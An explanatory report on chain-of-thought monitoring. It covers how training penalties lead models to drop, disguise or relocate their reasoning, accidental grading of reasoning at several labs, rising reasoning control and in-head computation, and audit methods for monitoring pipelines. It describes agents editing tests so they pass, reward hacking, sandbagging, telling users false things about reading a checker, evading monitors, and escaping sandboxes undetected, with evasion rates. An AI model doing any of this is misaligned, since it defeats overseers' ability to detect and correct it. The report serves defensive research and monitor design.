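How a developer trains a model partly determines whether it writes down its plan. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times, a grader (such as a program that runs tests or a language model with a scoring guide) scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. If a penalty applies to only one part of the output, training favors attempts that keep the penalized text out of that part.

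Suppose a developer penalizes the coding agent for mentioning skipped tests in its thinking block, and the agent can't fix the date test. It can avoid the penalty in four ways.

| Response to the penalty | Thinking block | Rest of the output | The date test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior improves | "I can't fix this, so I'll report it." | "The date test still fails." | Still runs |
| Reasoning dropped | "Checking the date module." | Nothing about skipping | Skipped |
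| Reasoning disguised | "I'll let the date test rest." | Nothing about skipping | Skipped |
| Reasoning moved | "Checking the date module." | A code comment: "Can't find the cause, skipping." | Skipped |

If the grader also rewards a passing test suite, the honest attempt scores lowest of the four.

A monitor that reads the whole transcript can still find reasoning that has moved, and a more capable monitor may recognize disguised reasoning, but no monitor can read reasoning that the model never wrote. Whether a penalty leads a model to move its reasoning, disguise it, or stop writing it probably depends on how much the model needs the text. An agent can skip a test without working anything out, so it can leave out the sentence about skipping the test and still skip it. But if it needs a long calculation that it can't do in its activations, it has to write that calculation somewhere.

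### Penalizing the reasoning itself

In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known experiment on this, described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They gave an agent small codebases with failing tests and rewarded it when all the tests passed. They told the agent not to edit the tests but left it able to. A solution counted as cheating if it passed only with the agent's edits to the tests. GPT-4o monitored the agent by reading only its chain of thought.

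Under the ordinary reward, the agent learned to cheat and wrote openly about it, so the monitor caught almost every case. The researchers then trained another agent that earned the reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. This agent cheated less but still fairly often, and the monitor caught almost none of its cheating. In one example, the agent discussed several possible fixes and some files to check, then changed a test so that it would pass trivially. The agent no longer stated its intent to cheat in its reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show that it stated it anywhere else.

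The penalty seemed to work early in training, when the penalized agent wrote more genuine solutions than the unpenalized one and cheated no more often. A developer who stopped checking then would have kept the penalty. The researchers saw what happened later only because they could detect cheating without reading the reasoning, which developers usually can't do for harder tasks. They also point out that hacks this simple succeed only against a monitor that can't see the agent's actions.

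*Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision* also found that models can learn to disguise their reasoning by encoding it when training supervises their chain of thought.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google has since published figures from a penalty that reached the reasoning by mistake. The penalty was for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduce Google's approach to safety and security for that model, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed results from its safety card:

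| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The number of hacks the model mentioned probably fell by much less than 61%. Suppose the run began with 100 hacks, of which the model mentioned 89 and kept silent about 11. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, the run would end with 126, of which about 80 were mentioned and 46 were silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only a tenth. This calculation is rough because the 26% refers to features associated with hacking, not confirmed hacks. But it suggests that the model also wrote about the hacks it still mentioned more briefly or in different words.

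In a comparable run after Google removed the grader's access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the most likely cause. The run that Google analyzed was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ in a larger run.

Here too, the model mainly left reasoning out, though it may have disguised some of it. The figures can't rule out that it also moved some elsewhere. If Google looked for mentions of a hack only in the reasoning, it would have counted a hack that the model explained in a code comment as unmentioned.

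### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

After the 2025 experiment, OpenAI kept a policy against grading the chain of thought of its reasoning models. It later built an automated system to detect such grading, scanned its earlier training runs, and found that some graders had been reading the reasoning. This had happened during the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and every Instant model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but not during that of GPT-5.5. According to an outside assessment by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, titled *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

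Anthropic disclosed a larger exposure in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The code that computes rewards had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. This code sometimes included preference models, which score outputs by how much people would like them. The affected episodes came from operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

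Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, separate error during the training of Opus 4.6, which exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because its staff had not clearly agreed to avoid this. Redwood blames the company's processes more than any single bug, arguing that Anthropic should have checked for other errors after finding the first one in Opus 4.6.

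#### Was a parser to blame?

A bug in separating reasoning from output could cause this kind of exposure. If a reasoning parser puts the reasoning in the answer field, as vLLM's did with GLM-4.7, a monitor that reads only the reasoning field would miss it, but a grader would see it as part of the answer, and its scores would train the model on that reasoning.

The published accounts don't establish whether that happened at either company. Anthropic attributes the exposure to a "technical error", and Redwood could only speculate about the details. Redwood's review of the OpenAI incident doesn't give a cause either.

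The problem at Anthropic affected only three kinds of task, which suggests that a shared parser wasn't the cause, since a faulty one would probably have affected every kind. Redwood guesses that many groups were building training environments (tasks together with the software that runs and scores them) in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. If so, the parser could have worked perfectly while someone building an environment passed the wrong variable to the grader.

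#### How much harm the grading did

OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it says it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. The monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability* also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant to check this, but not that of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

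OpenAI also ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. In all but one of them, the grading affected more samples than it had in any released model, and the properties the company measured did not change.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. For example, two graders with differently worded prompts might disagree 3% of the time. Access to the reasoning could then change 1% of scores without anyone noticing. The reviewer guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case the pressure on the reasoning could be equivalent to training directly on 1.5 billion:

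```
10,000,000,000,000 tokens × 1.5% of trajectories × 1% of scores = 1,500,000,000 tokens
```

That may still be more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of the question has used. OpenAI knows the actual amount but treats it as commercially sensitive.

Redwood also describes a harm that the monitorability score would miss. The model might mention a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or 15 in every million overall, and the grader might mark it down only there. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Over a long training run, the model could learn to omit those mentions while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they think this scenario is unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. The reviewer estimates that there is perhaps a 3% chance that the grading suppressed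 such mentions.

The two assessments are compatible, because OpenAI measured how well monitors detect common kinds of behavior, while Redwood is worried about rare statements. Even in Redwood's scenario, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful action. But the developer would lose earlier evidence of the model's goals, and later models trained on its outputs might also omit such statements. Redwood's verdict also depends on trusting OpenAI. The reviewer writes that the published case would not convince a reader who suspected the company of selecting its evidence.

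Anthropic says it doesn't know how much the error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. Anthropic's risk report relies less on the chain of thought than OpenAI's monitoring does, and Redwood takes this as a reason not to judge the rest of Anthropic's safety work by these incidents.

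### Grading only the output can still change the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to protect it. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, a 2025 research note, reports that penalizing only the output of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, during training also changed its reasoning, an effect the note calls "feedback spillover".

In the simplest task, the model had to work out which objects would activate a detector, then give its answer with a short explanation. Training penalized the model for using the word "detector" in the output. In some runs, the word also disappeared completely from the chain of thought, where it carried no penalty.

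A second task had no honest solution. The model had to find the size of the largest island on a grid, but the researchers had altered the expected answer so that a correct calculation would fail. To pass, the model had to read the expected answer in the checking program or change the program. When the researchers penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the model almost stopped using it in its reasoning as well. It still read the answer from the checking program and passed as often as before, but in its reasoning it tended to call the number "the answer", a mild form of disguise.

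The most informative version replaced the banned phrase with a language model that judged whether the output talked about reading the checking program. Early in training, the reasoning of the model being trained mentioned the program and the number in it. Later, the model started solving the grid again as if it had never seen the number. In most attempts it also told the user that it couldn't read the program, in the same turn that it read it. This time the model had dropped the part of its reasoning that revealed it had read the program, although no grader had ever seen that reasoning.

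The note proposes two mechanisms. First, the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so a habit that training instills in one can appear in the other. Second, a model's output depends on the reasoning that precedes it, so reasoning that avoids a topic makes the output more likely to avoid it too, and training rewards the reasoning and output together.

Each mechanism suggests a different fix. For the first, the researchers used one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output. This sometimes kept "detector" in the reasoning, but results varied widely from run to run. For the second, they propose a change to the training update. Ordinarily, the total reward adjusts both parts of the text:

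```
ordinary: (task reward + output penalty) × (reasoning gradient + output gradient)
modified: task reward × reasoning gradient
          + (task reward + output penalty) × output gradient
```

A gradient here is the direction to adjust the weights to make that text more likely. In the modified update, the penalty no longer strengthens reasoning that leads to a clean output. The researchers had not tested this change when they published the note.

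The evidence comes from one small model on toy tasks. The model trained with the judge's penalty also passed less often (82.6%, compared with 93.8% without it), though a run four times longer reached 87%. One reader of the note expected less spillover in larger models, which may distinguish more sharply between reasoning and output. Another reviewed the code for the judge experiment for two hours and found no errors.

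Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that every large model makes that distinction. He guesses that Claude doesn't separate the thinking field from the output very strongly and sometimes does its thinking in the output. If so, ordinary grading of the output would train on that reasoning directly, and any habit this teaches could spread to the thinking field. He thinks this has affected Claude's reasoning more than the accidents did. No published measurement supports his opinion, but it gives developers a reason to check how much of a model's reasoning is already in the text that graders read.

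A model with a sharper separation, able to write freely in one place and guardedly in another, may resist spillover, but it could also move a penalized thought elsewhere more easily. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its thinking.

### Length penalties and format rewards

Developers also reward reasoning for being short, because tokens cost money, and for appearing in the right layout. None of the experiments above tests whether these rewards move reasoning into the answer. Baker and colleagues conjecture that rewarding short reasoning would instead lead the model to do more of its reasoning in its activations and write less of it anywhere.

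Penalizing only the tokens in the thinking block could teach a model to move its reasoning into the answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and loses 0.0005 points for each token in the thinking block. An attempt with 1,000 tokens of thinking scores 0.5. If the model writes 800 of those tokens in its answer instead, it scores 0.9. Training would favor the second attempt even though nobody intended to hide the reasoning. A penalty on total length would score both attempts the same, so a developer who needs shorter output should count every token.

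Format rewards can help monitoring or hurt it. If the grader checks that the model opens and closes its thinking block correctly, parsers have fewer irregular outputs to handle. But an empty block also passes that check, so a developer who also penalizes long thinking would be rewarding empty blocks, which give the monitor nothing to read.

The closest measurements come from Liu and Honavar, who found more reasoning in hybrid models' answers after training with thinking turned off. They didn't use a length penalty or a format reward, so we can only guess whether those rewards have the same effect. A training team could test this fairly easily by running the same tasks with and without the penalty and comparing where the reasoning ends up.

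### Checking what the graders read

A training team can look for accidental grading of reasoning by saving the exact input to each grader and searching it for reasoning. Redwood Research estimates that reading 100 random inputs would probably have revealed Anthropic's 8% error, if the reader knew what to look for. This method would be much less likely to reveal the other incidents. The figures below assume that the reader recognizes every input that contains reasoning.

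| Incident | Share exposed | Chance that 100 random inputs include one | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | More than 99.9% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Earlier error in Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01% | Less than 1% | About 30,000 or more |

Sampling a few inputs from every environment works better than sampling from the whole run, because an error in a small environment is then as likely to appear as one in a large environment. The team should also take extra samples from the end of training, where the earlier Opus 4.6 error was concentrated.

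A program can check every input to the grader by taking the reasoning from the model's raw output and searching the input for any long run of the same words. Some matches will be harmless, such as code that the model drafted in its reasoning and repeated in its answer. The program should use the markers in the raw output to find the reasoning, because a parser that had misclassified the reasoning as an answer would return no reasoning to search for. It should also search the grader's input for stray thinking tags.

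Redwood suggests another test, which is to change only the reasoning in a trajectory and see whether the reward changes. This works whether the grader is ordinary code or a language model. But language models grade inconsistently, and that noise can hide a small effect, as OpenAI's comparison shows. If the team can see the grader's input, it can compare the two inputs instead of the two scores. The inputs will be identical if the grader has no access to the reasoning.

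The team should run these checks on each new environment before training starts, because an audit after the run can only protect the next model. Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments in advance would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

### Tracking where reasoning appears during training

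Spillover or a length penalty can still affect the model's reasoning even when the grader's inputs are clean. To detect these effects, the team can save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and give each one the same tasks. Some tasks should let the team detect a shortcut without reading the model's explanation, as Baker and colleagues did by undoing the agent's changes to the tests.

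For each shortcut, a reviewer or a language model then searches the whole raw output for where the model explained it. In this invented example, each row covers 100 attempts in which the agent skipped a test.

| Checkpoint | Explained in the thinking block | Explained only elsewhere | Not explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Later, if reasoning has moved | 40 | 50 | 10 |
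| Later, if the model has dropped or disguised it | 40 | 10 | 50 |

A monitor reading the thinking block would show the same fall, from 80 to 40, in both later cases. The team has to search the full output to learn whether reading more of the transcript would recover the explanations. The paraphrasing test for steganography can help separate disguised reasoning from dropped reasoning, although a model that merely used a euphemism would probably pass it.

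The total number of shortcuts also matters. If skipped tests fall from 100 to 20 and the number the model explains in its thinking block falls from 80 to 16, mentions have dropped by 80% because the model skips fewer tests. Google's comparison run is also useful, since reasoning can change during training for reasons unrelated to a penalty.

The first check should come before reinforcement learning begins. Developers sometimes start training a new model on text from an older one, and the new model may inherit the older one's habits about what to write and where. Anthropic discloses that it trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models, and that filters with access to the chain of thought had screened some of those transcripts. That screening could affect a model's reasoning before any grader scores it.

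The results of this tracking should never become part of the reward, or the model will learn to satisfy the tracker. Even using them to decide which environments to repair has a slight effect. Baker and colleagues note that if a team fixes only the flaws that a model's reasoning reveals, the model can keep earning rewards from flaws it exploits without mentioning them in its reasoning. They had not found evidence of this in their own runs. A team can reduce the risk by also looking for flaws with methods that don't use the reasoning, such as rerunning finished work against tests the model couldn't edit.

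## Judging whether a model could move its reasoning on purpose

A training penalty can move a model's reasoning without the model intending it. To move it on purpose, a model must be able to control where and how it writes its reasoning, and to do the task without writing the part that would alert a monitor in the usual place.

To hide its decision to skip the date test it can't fix, the coding agent would have to make the edit without mentioning the skip in its thinking block. The edit is probably the easier part, since such a simple decision needs little written reasoning and the agent can put what it does need in a tool argument. Until recently, the main obstacle was controlling what it wrote in the thinking block.

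### Models that announced their plans

In August 2025, METR published a note extending an experiment by Google DeepMind. Models had to answer a hard science question while making their reasoning look as if it belonged to another subject, such as chemistry instead of physics. A monitor judged whether the reasoning was really about the hidden subject. METR used 152 questions on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better with written reasoning than without it, so the models couldn't easily answer without writing out their reasoning.

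With reasoning mode off, the models worked through the problem in their visible answers. They tried the disguise, but they couldn't evade even the weaker monitors without getting many more questions wrong. Given one disguised response and one ordinary response, GPT-4o-mini would rate the disguised one as more suspicious about 82% of the time, and o3 about 94%.

With reasoning mode on, the monitors nearly always caught the models, because the models began their native reasoning by stating the plan to disguise it. According to METR, they did this because training had not rewarded models for following instructions inside their reasoning.

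This is one of the few experiments to give models the same task in two places. The later study in which Claude Sonnet 4 sandbagged covertly far more often when it reasoned in its output supports the same conclusion. But METR warned against reading too much into the confessions. The prompt had given the models a plan, and they may have written it down because they were working out how to follow it. A model with a subtler goal of its own, or one whose training had penalized its reasoning, might not write its plan down.

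### Low control in March 2026

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, directly measures how well models can control their reasoning. It introduces CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing test with one instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords, use only lowercase letters or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

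Across 13 reasoning models, scores for following such instructions in their reasoning ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models were much better at following them in their answers. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it, which shows that they had understood the task.

Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, although the effect tapered off. Longer reasoning reduced control. Further training also reduced it in the model OpenAI tracked, a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. The researchers also searched automatically for prompts that would raise the scores, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

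OpenAI concluded that models' control over their reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. It said it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low, and proposed the test as an early warning.

The 15.4% ceiling applied only to the models OpenAI had tested. In an October forum post, Cheng pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any current model, and that nobody had noticed because it came out before the test existed. Another reader replied that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusual in several ways, so it may not reflect a wider trend. But its case shows that a model can have this ability for months before anyone measures it.

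### A sharp rise with GPT-6 Astra

The warning came in September. OpenAI ran the question-answering part of CoT-Control on GPT-6 Astra, and UK AISI ran its own tests before the release.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction, in reasoning of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed the constraint (UK AISI) | Not given | 48% | 93% |
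| Difficulty of mathematics solved without written steps (UK AISI) | Not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The first two rows come from different tests, so their percentages can't be compared with each other, but both show a large increase. OpenAI found the same pattern on all three question sets and all eight kinds of instruction.

One example in the system card shows how the models differ. Both were told to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters throughout their reasoning on a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether and how to obey, then solved the problem in ordinary prose. Astra followed the instruction from the first word, and both models got the right answer.

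Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the March study found. OpenAI is fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that a change in architecture wasn't responsible. OpenAI found that control rose together with the ability to work without written reasoning. The correlation doesn't show which causes which, but a link is plausible because a model that needs fewer written steps has more freedom over what it writes.

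Astra's rise is consistent with OpenAI's November study of the model lifecycle, which found that reinforcement learning can increase control. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the training, so developers can't assume that more reinforcement learning will keep control low.

### Doing without written steps

The last row of the table measures what a model can do in its internal activations. UK AISI estimates how long each competition problem would take a strong student, then finds the difficulty at which the model, answering immediately, gets half the problems right. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Its December trends report, by Taylor and colleagues, has similar findings. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes,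 compared with about six minutes for the best model tested before it.

A model with thinking turned off can still reason in a tool call or the visible answer. OpenAI's own tests therefore included tasks that required an immediate number, which left the model nowhere to write out its reasoning. Astra could do many more of these tasks than earlier models. A good result on a coding task, by contrast, wouldn't show whether the model had reasoned in its activations or written its reasoning somewhere else.

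This ability seems to grow as base models get better at predicting text, which developers measure as lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for this beyond OpenAI's lifecycle study and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so makes models more capable, so this cause is harder to remove than a grader that reads the wrong field. Astra reportedly runs text through the same layers repeatedly, an architecture that can also help a model move its reasoning. OpenAI rules out architecture only as an explanation for Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

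### Length still limits control

The trends report also tested whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to. 凤凰网 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty doing it consistently over tens of thousands of words.

Length helps a monitor because a single slip can give the model away. As a rough illustration, suppose a model has a 60.9% chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without a slip, and that each further 1,000 tokens carries the same independent risk. Its chance of getting through 10,000 tokens would be under 1%:

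```
0.609^10 ≈ 0.007
```

The actual decline is probably slower, because real slips aren't independent and Astra has produced some very long reasoning that followed its instruction throughout. The protection also depends on the misconduct needing a lot of reasoning. An agent that only has to decide to skip a test could finish reasoning before it slips.

OpenAI tested the harder case with mathematics problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. It asked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to solve them secretly during a software task, and checked both their reasoning and their actions in case the working appeared in a tool call. Neither model could do this undetected. Sol failed almost completely on some problems that it could normally solve. Astra solved those problems, but a monitor that read the whole transcript looking for irrelevant mathematics caught it every time. OpenAI takes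 this as evidence that Astra can't hide reasoning that it needs to write out.

### What happens when researchers ask for evasion

OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave and measured how often monitors noticed. In one test, Astra had to attack a decoy system. In the others, it had to deliberately do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge or on coding tasks. The percentages are the shares of successful attacks or deliberate failures that the monitor flagged.

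| Task | What Astra knew about the monitor | Monitor of the reasoning | Monitor of the whole transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the decoy | Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| | A monitor reads the reasoning | Substantially lower | 100% |
| | The same, with an order to evade it | Lower still | 100% |
| Fail the questions | A monitor reads the reasoning | About the same as without the warning | Close to 0% |
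| | The same, with an order to evade it | Under 11% | Close to 0% |
| Fail the coding tasks | The same, with an order to evade it | 0% | 2.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol also failed the multiple-choice questions when asked to, but its reasoning nearly always showed that it was failing on purpose, even when it was told to evade the monitor.

In the decoy test, reading the whole transcript was enough to catch the attack without the missing reasoning, because the attack itself was incriminating. It didn't help with deliberate failure, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one. The comparison slightly disadvantages the whole-transcript monitor, which was looking for misbehavior in general, while the reasoning monitor was looking for deliberate failure. But even a better monitor would need some evidence of intent, and a model that keeps its intent out of its reasoning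 may not reveal it anywhere else.

In another test, OpenAI used a reconstruction of its systems and told models to sabotage those systems while doing real coding work. Astra evaded monitors of the reasoning much more often than Sol, especially at low reasoning effort, but almost never evaded a sensitive monitor of the whole transcript. It had some success against a stricter measure: whether OpenAI's production system would rate the incident serious enough to page the security team.

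### Ability, inclination and place

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledges that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade. Such tests show what a model can do, but they reveal little about what it would do without the instruction. 凤凰网 notes that UK AISI has no data on how often models leave out content in ordinary use. The institute's pre-release tests of Astra also did not measure whether the model actually evades monitors.

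The decoy test comes closest to measuring inclination. In its second condition, only Astra's belief about the monitor changed, and nobody told it to hide. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks at the highest effort settings it wrote none and went straight to tool calls. That points to intent, but OpenAI had ordered the attack because Astra rarely attacked the decoy by itself. A model following an order to attack may assume that the user also wants secrecy. The same warning about the monitor had no such effect when the task was to fail questions.

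The decoy test also doesn't show whether Astra moved some of its reasoning out of the monitor's view or did without it. OpenAI reports that the reasoning got shorter, but not whether comments or notes in the tool calls got longer, which would mean that some of the reasoning had moved there.

CoT-Control has the same gap. Telling a model to avoid a keyword tests whether it can keep a thought out of its reasoning, but moving the thought also requires writing it somewhere else, and the test doesn't check whether the keyword appears in the answer. Nearly all of this research varies what a model writes in its reasoning but not where the model writes it.

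Evidence of what influenced a model can appear in its answer rather than its reasoning even without any instruction to hide it. In one of its usual monitorability tests on Astra, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning tended to give what looked like an independent argument, so a monitor of the reasoning did worse than it had with Sol. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, and a monitor of actions and answers did better. OpenAI compared overall scores, so it isn't clear how often a single response left the opinion out of the reasoning and then cited it in the answer. Wherever that happened, a monitor of the reasoning alone would have missed the evidence in the answer. This hardly looks like concealment, since a model trying to hide the influence would have little reason to mention it to the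 user.

Astra's monitorability is lower in these ordinary tests mostly because it writes less reasoning and more often leaves it empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, much of the gap closed, although not on every test. Outside developers may struggle to notice this change because they see only summaries of the reasoning. UK AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

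### How worried to be

In May 2026, Taylor, first author of the UK AISI trends report, gave his personal view that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, for example by monitoring their reasoning or because the systems admit it. Much of the evidence since then is compatible with this. Astra still can't hide long reasoning, and monitors that read everything catch most blatant attacks. OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol.

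That last comparison is weaker than it looks. The flags come from a monitor, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is harder to monitor, so some of the difference could be misconduct that the monitor missed. Astra also mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The gap in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had mentioned this, but that can't exclude tasks where a model suspected a test without writing it down.

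By December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Semafor reported that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had called Astra's ability to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head" extremely concerning when the model was released. The worry is that the two abilities needed for concealment are improving together, partly through the same training that makes models more useful. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as this continues. The tests could also become less reliable. When OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable, monitors caught less of its cheating on coding tasks, so a model might be able to deliberately influence its own assessment to look safe.

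Monitoring actions is a weaker fallback than it used to be. In the trends report, researchers asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes were about 16% of the total. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. A newer model under a code name escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts, so the rate has not risen with every new model.

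The evidence justifies treating current frontier models as able to keep a short incriminating thought out of their reasoning. It doesn't show that they often do so deliberately, and it gives even less support to the idea that they would deliberately write the thought somewhere else. A model that can do the reasoning without writing it down has no reason to put it in a code comment, where someone may find it. Moving the reasoning makes sense only if the model has to write it down and predicts that nobody will read it in the other place. As models do more reasoning in their activations, they will need to write less of it down, so deliberate concealment will more often mean leaving the reasoning out.

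## Testing for missed reasoning and responding when it is missing

A team can test whether its monitor receives the reasoning that a model writes down, though no test can recover reasoning the model never wrote. Most of this testing doesn't require a misbehaving model, because a faulty parser loses harmless text as easily as incriminating text.

### Collect the raw outputs

The team starts by saving the raw output of each model call and the exact text the monitor received. The monitor's text should be recorded at the last step before the monitor reads it, since software can still drop text after parsing, for example by shortening a long transcript. Both records need the same ID so that a program can match them.

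The collection should cover every combination of model, setting and tool that the agent uses. Two models and five tools, with thinking on or off and streaming on or off, make 40 combinations. Collecting them all is tedious, but many known faults affect only some combinations. For example, vLLM's base parser treats a missing tag differently when streaming is on, and one GLM model misplaced its tool calls only when the prompt passed about 8,000 tokens. The team should therefore include long sessions, forced tool calls, responses that hit the token limit, and failed attempts that the software retried.

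The provider of a closed model does not share the raw reasoning, so the first record a team has is the provider's response. The team's tests then cover only what its own software does with that response.

### Replay the known format faults

Next, the team alters copies of the saved outputs to reproduce known faults and sends them through its software. This doesn't require running a model, so it is cheap enough to repeat before every software update. A basic set would include:

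- output with only a closing tag, or with no tags at all
- text before the opening tag
- a second thinking block after the first
- reasoning in a field with an old or unfamiliar name
- a tool call inside the thinking block
- a badly formatted attempt followed by a successful one

The software passes if it delivers all the text to the monitor or stops with an error. It fails if the monitor receives an empty or shortened field and nobody gets a warning. Mislabeled text is a smaller problem, provided the monitor reads every field. The team can run the every-character check on the same files.

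### Plant marker sentences

Replays can only find faults that somebody has already thought of. To look for others, the team can plant a harmless sentence in each place where reasoning might appear, then search the monitor's input for it. The sentence should never occur by chance, such as "The green kettle is on shelf 48213", and should have a new number each time so a program can trace it.

The team should test the native reasoning, the visible answer, messages between tool calls, tool arguments, code comments, shell commands, and saved notes. File and folder names are also worth testing, since an agent can write words there too. In long transcripts, the team should put markers near the beginning, middle, and end, because a monitor with an input limit may receive only part of the text.

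Inserting marker sentences into saved outputs tests the team's own software precisely. Asking a live model to write them tests the whole route, including the provider's interface, but the model may put a marker in the wrong place or leave it out. This is a particular problem in native reasoning, where GPT-5.5 followed only 1.7% of instructions in OpenAI's test of medium-length reasoning. The team should count a live marker only if the raw output shows it in the intended place. If a closed model returns summaries, a missing marker is poor evidence of a fault, because the summarizer may have left it out as irrelevant.

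A marker that arrives shows only that the monitor received the text. The monitor might still fail to recognize misconduct there. METR found that monitors fairly often noticed an agent's odd behavior but didn't consider it suspicious enough to flag. Measuring whether a monitor recognizes misconduct requires transcripts of actual misconduct.

### Count how many markers arrive

If every marker arrives, the true miss rate may still be above zero. Suppose the software loses a fraction p of markers at random. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean result happen only 5% of the time:

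```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

If a team tests 300 markers and loses none, the upper bound on its software's loss rate is about 1%. With only 30 markers, the bound is about 10%, so the team can't rule out that its software loses one in every 11 or 12.

The calculation assumes independent trials. Software usually treats identical input identically, so sending the same output through a parser 300 times is little better than sending it once. The trials need to vary in task, length, tool and wording. A fault that loses every marker in one combination of settings will show up on the first trial of that combination, so the team should test all 40 combinations a few times before testing any of them 300 times. Larger numbers of trials help find intermittent faults, such as one that occurs only when a tag falls across two chunks of streamed text.

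In this invented example, the team tested four places:

| Place | Markers written | Markers received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking block | 300 | 300 | Miss rate no higher than about 1% |
| Message between tool calls | 300 | 300 | Miss rate no higher than about 1% |
| Code comment | 60 | 60 | Miss rate no higher than about 5% |
| Failed attempt that the software retried | 60 | 0 | The monitor received none of them |

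Overall, the monitor received 660 of 720 markers, or 92%. A team that reported only this figure would hide that its monitor never receives failed attempts.

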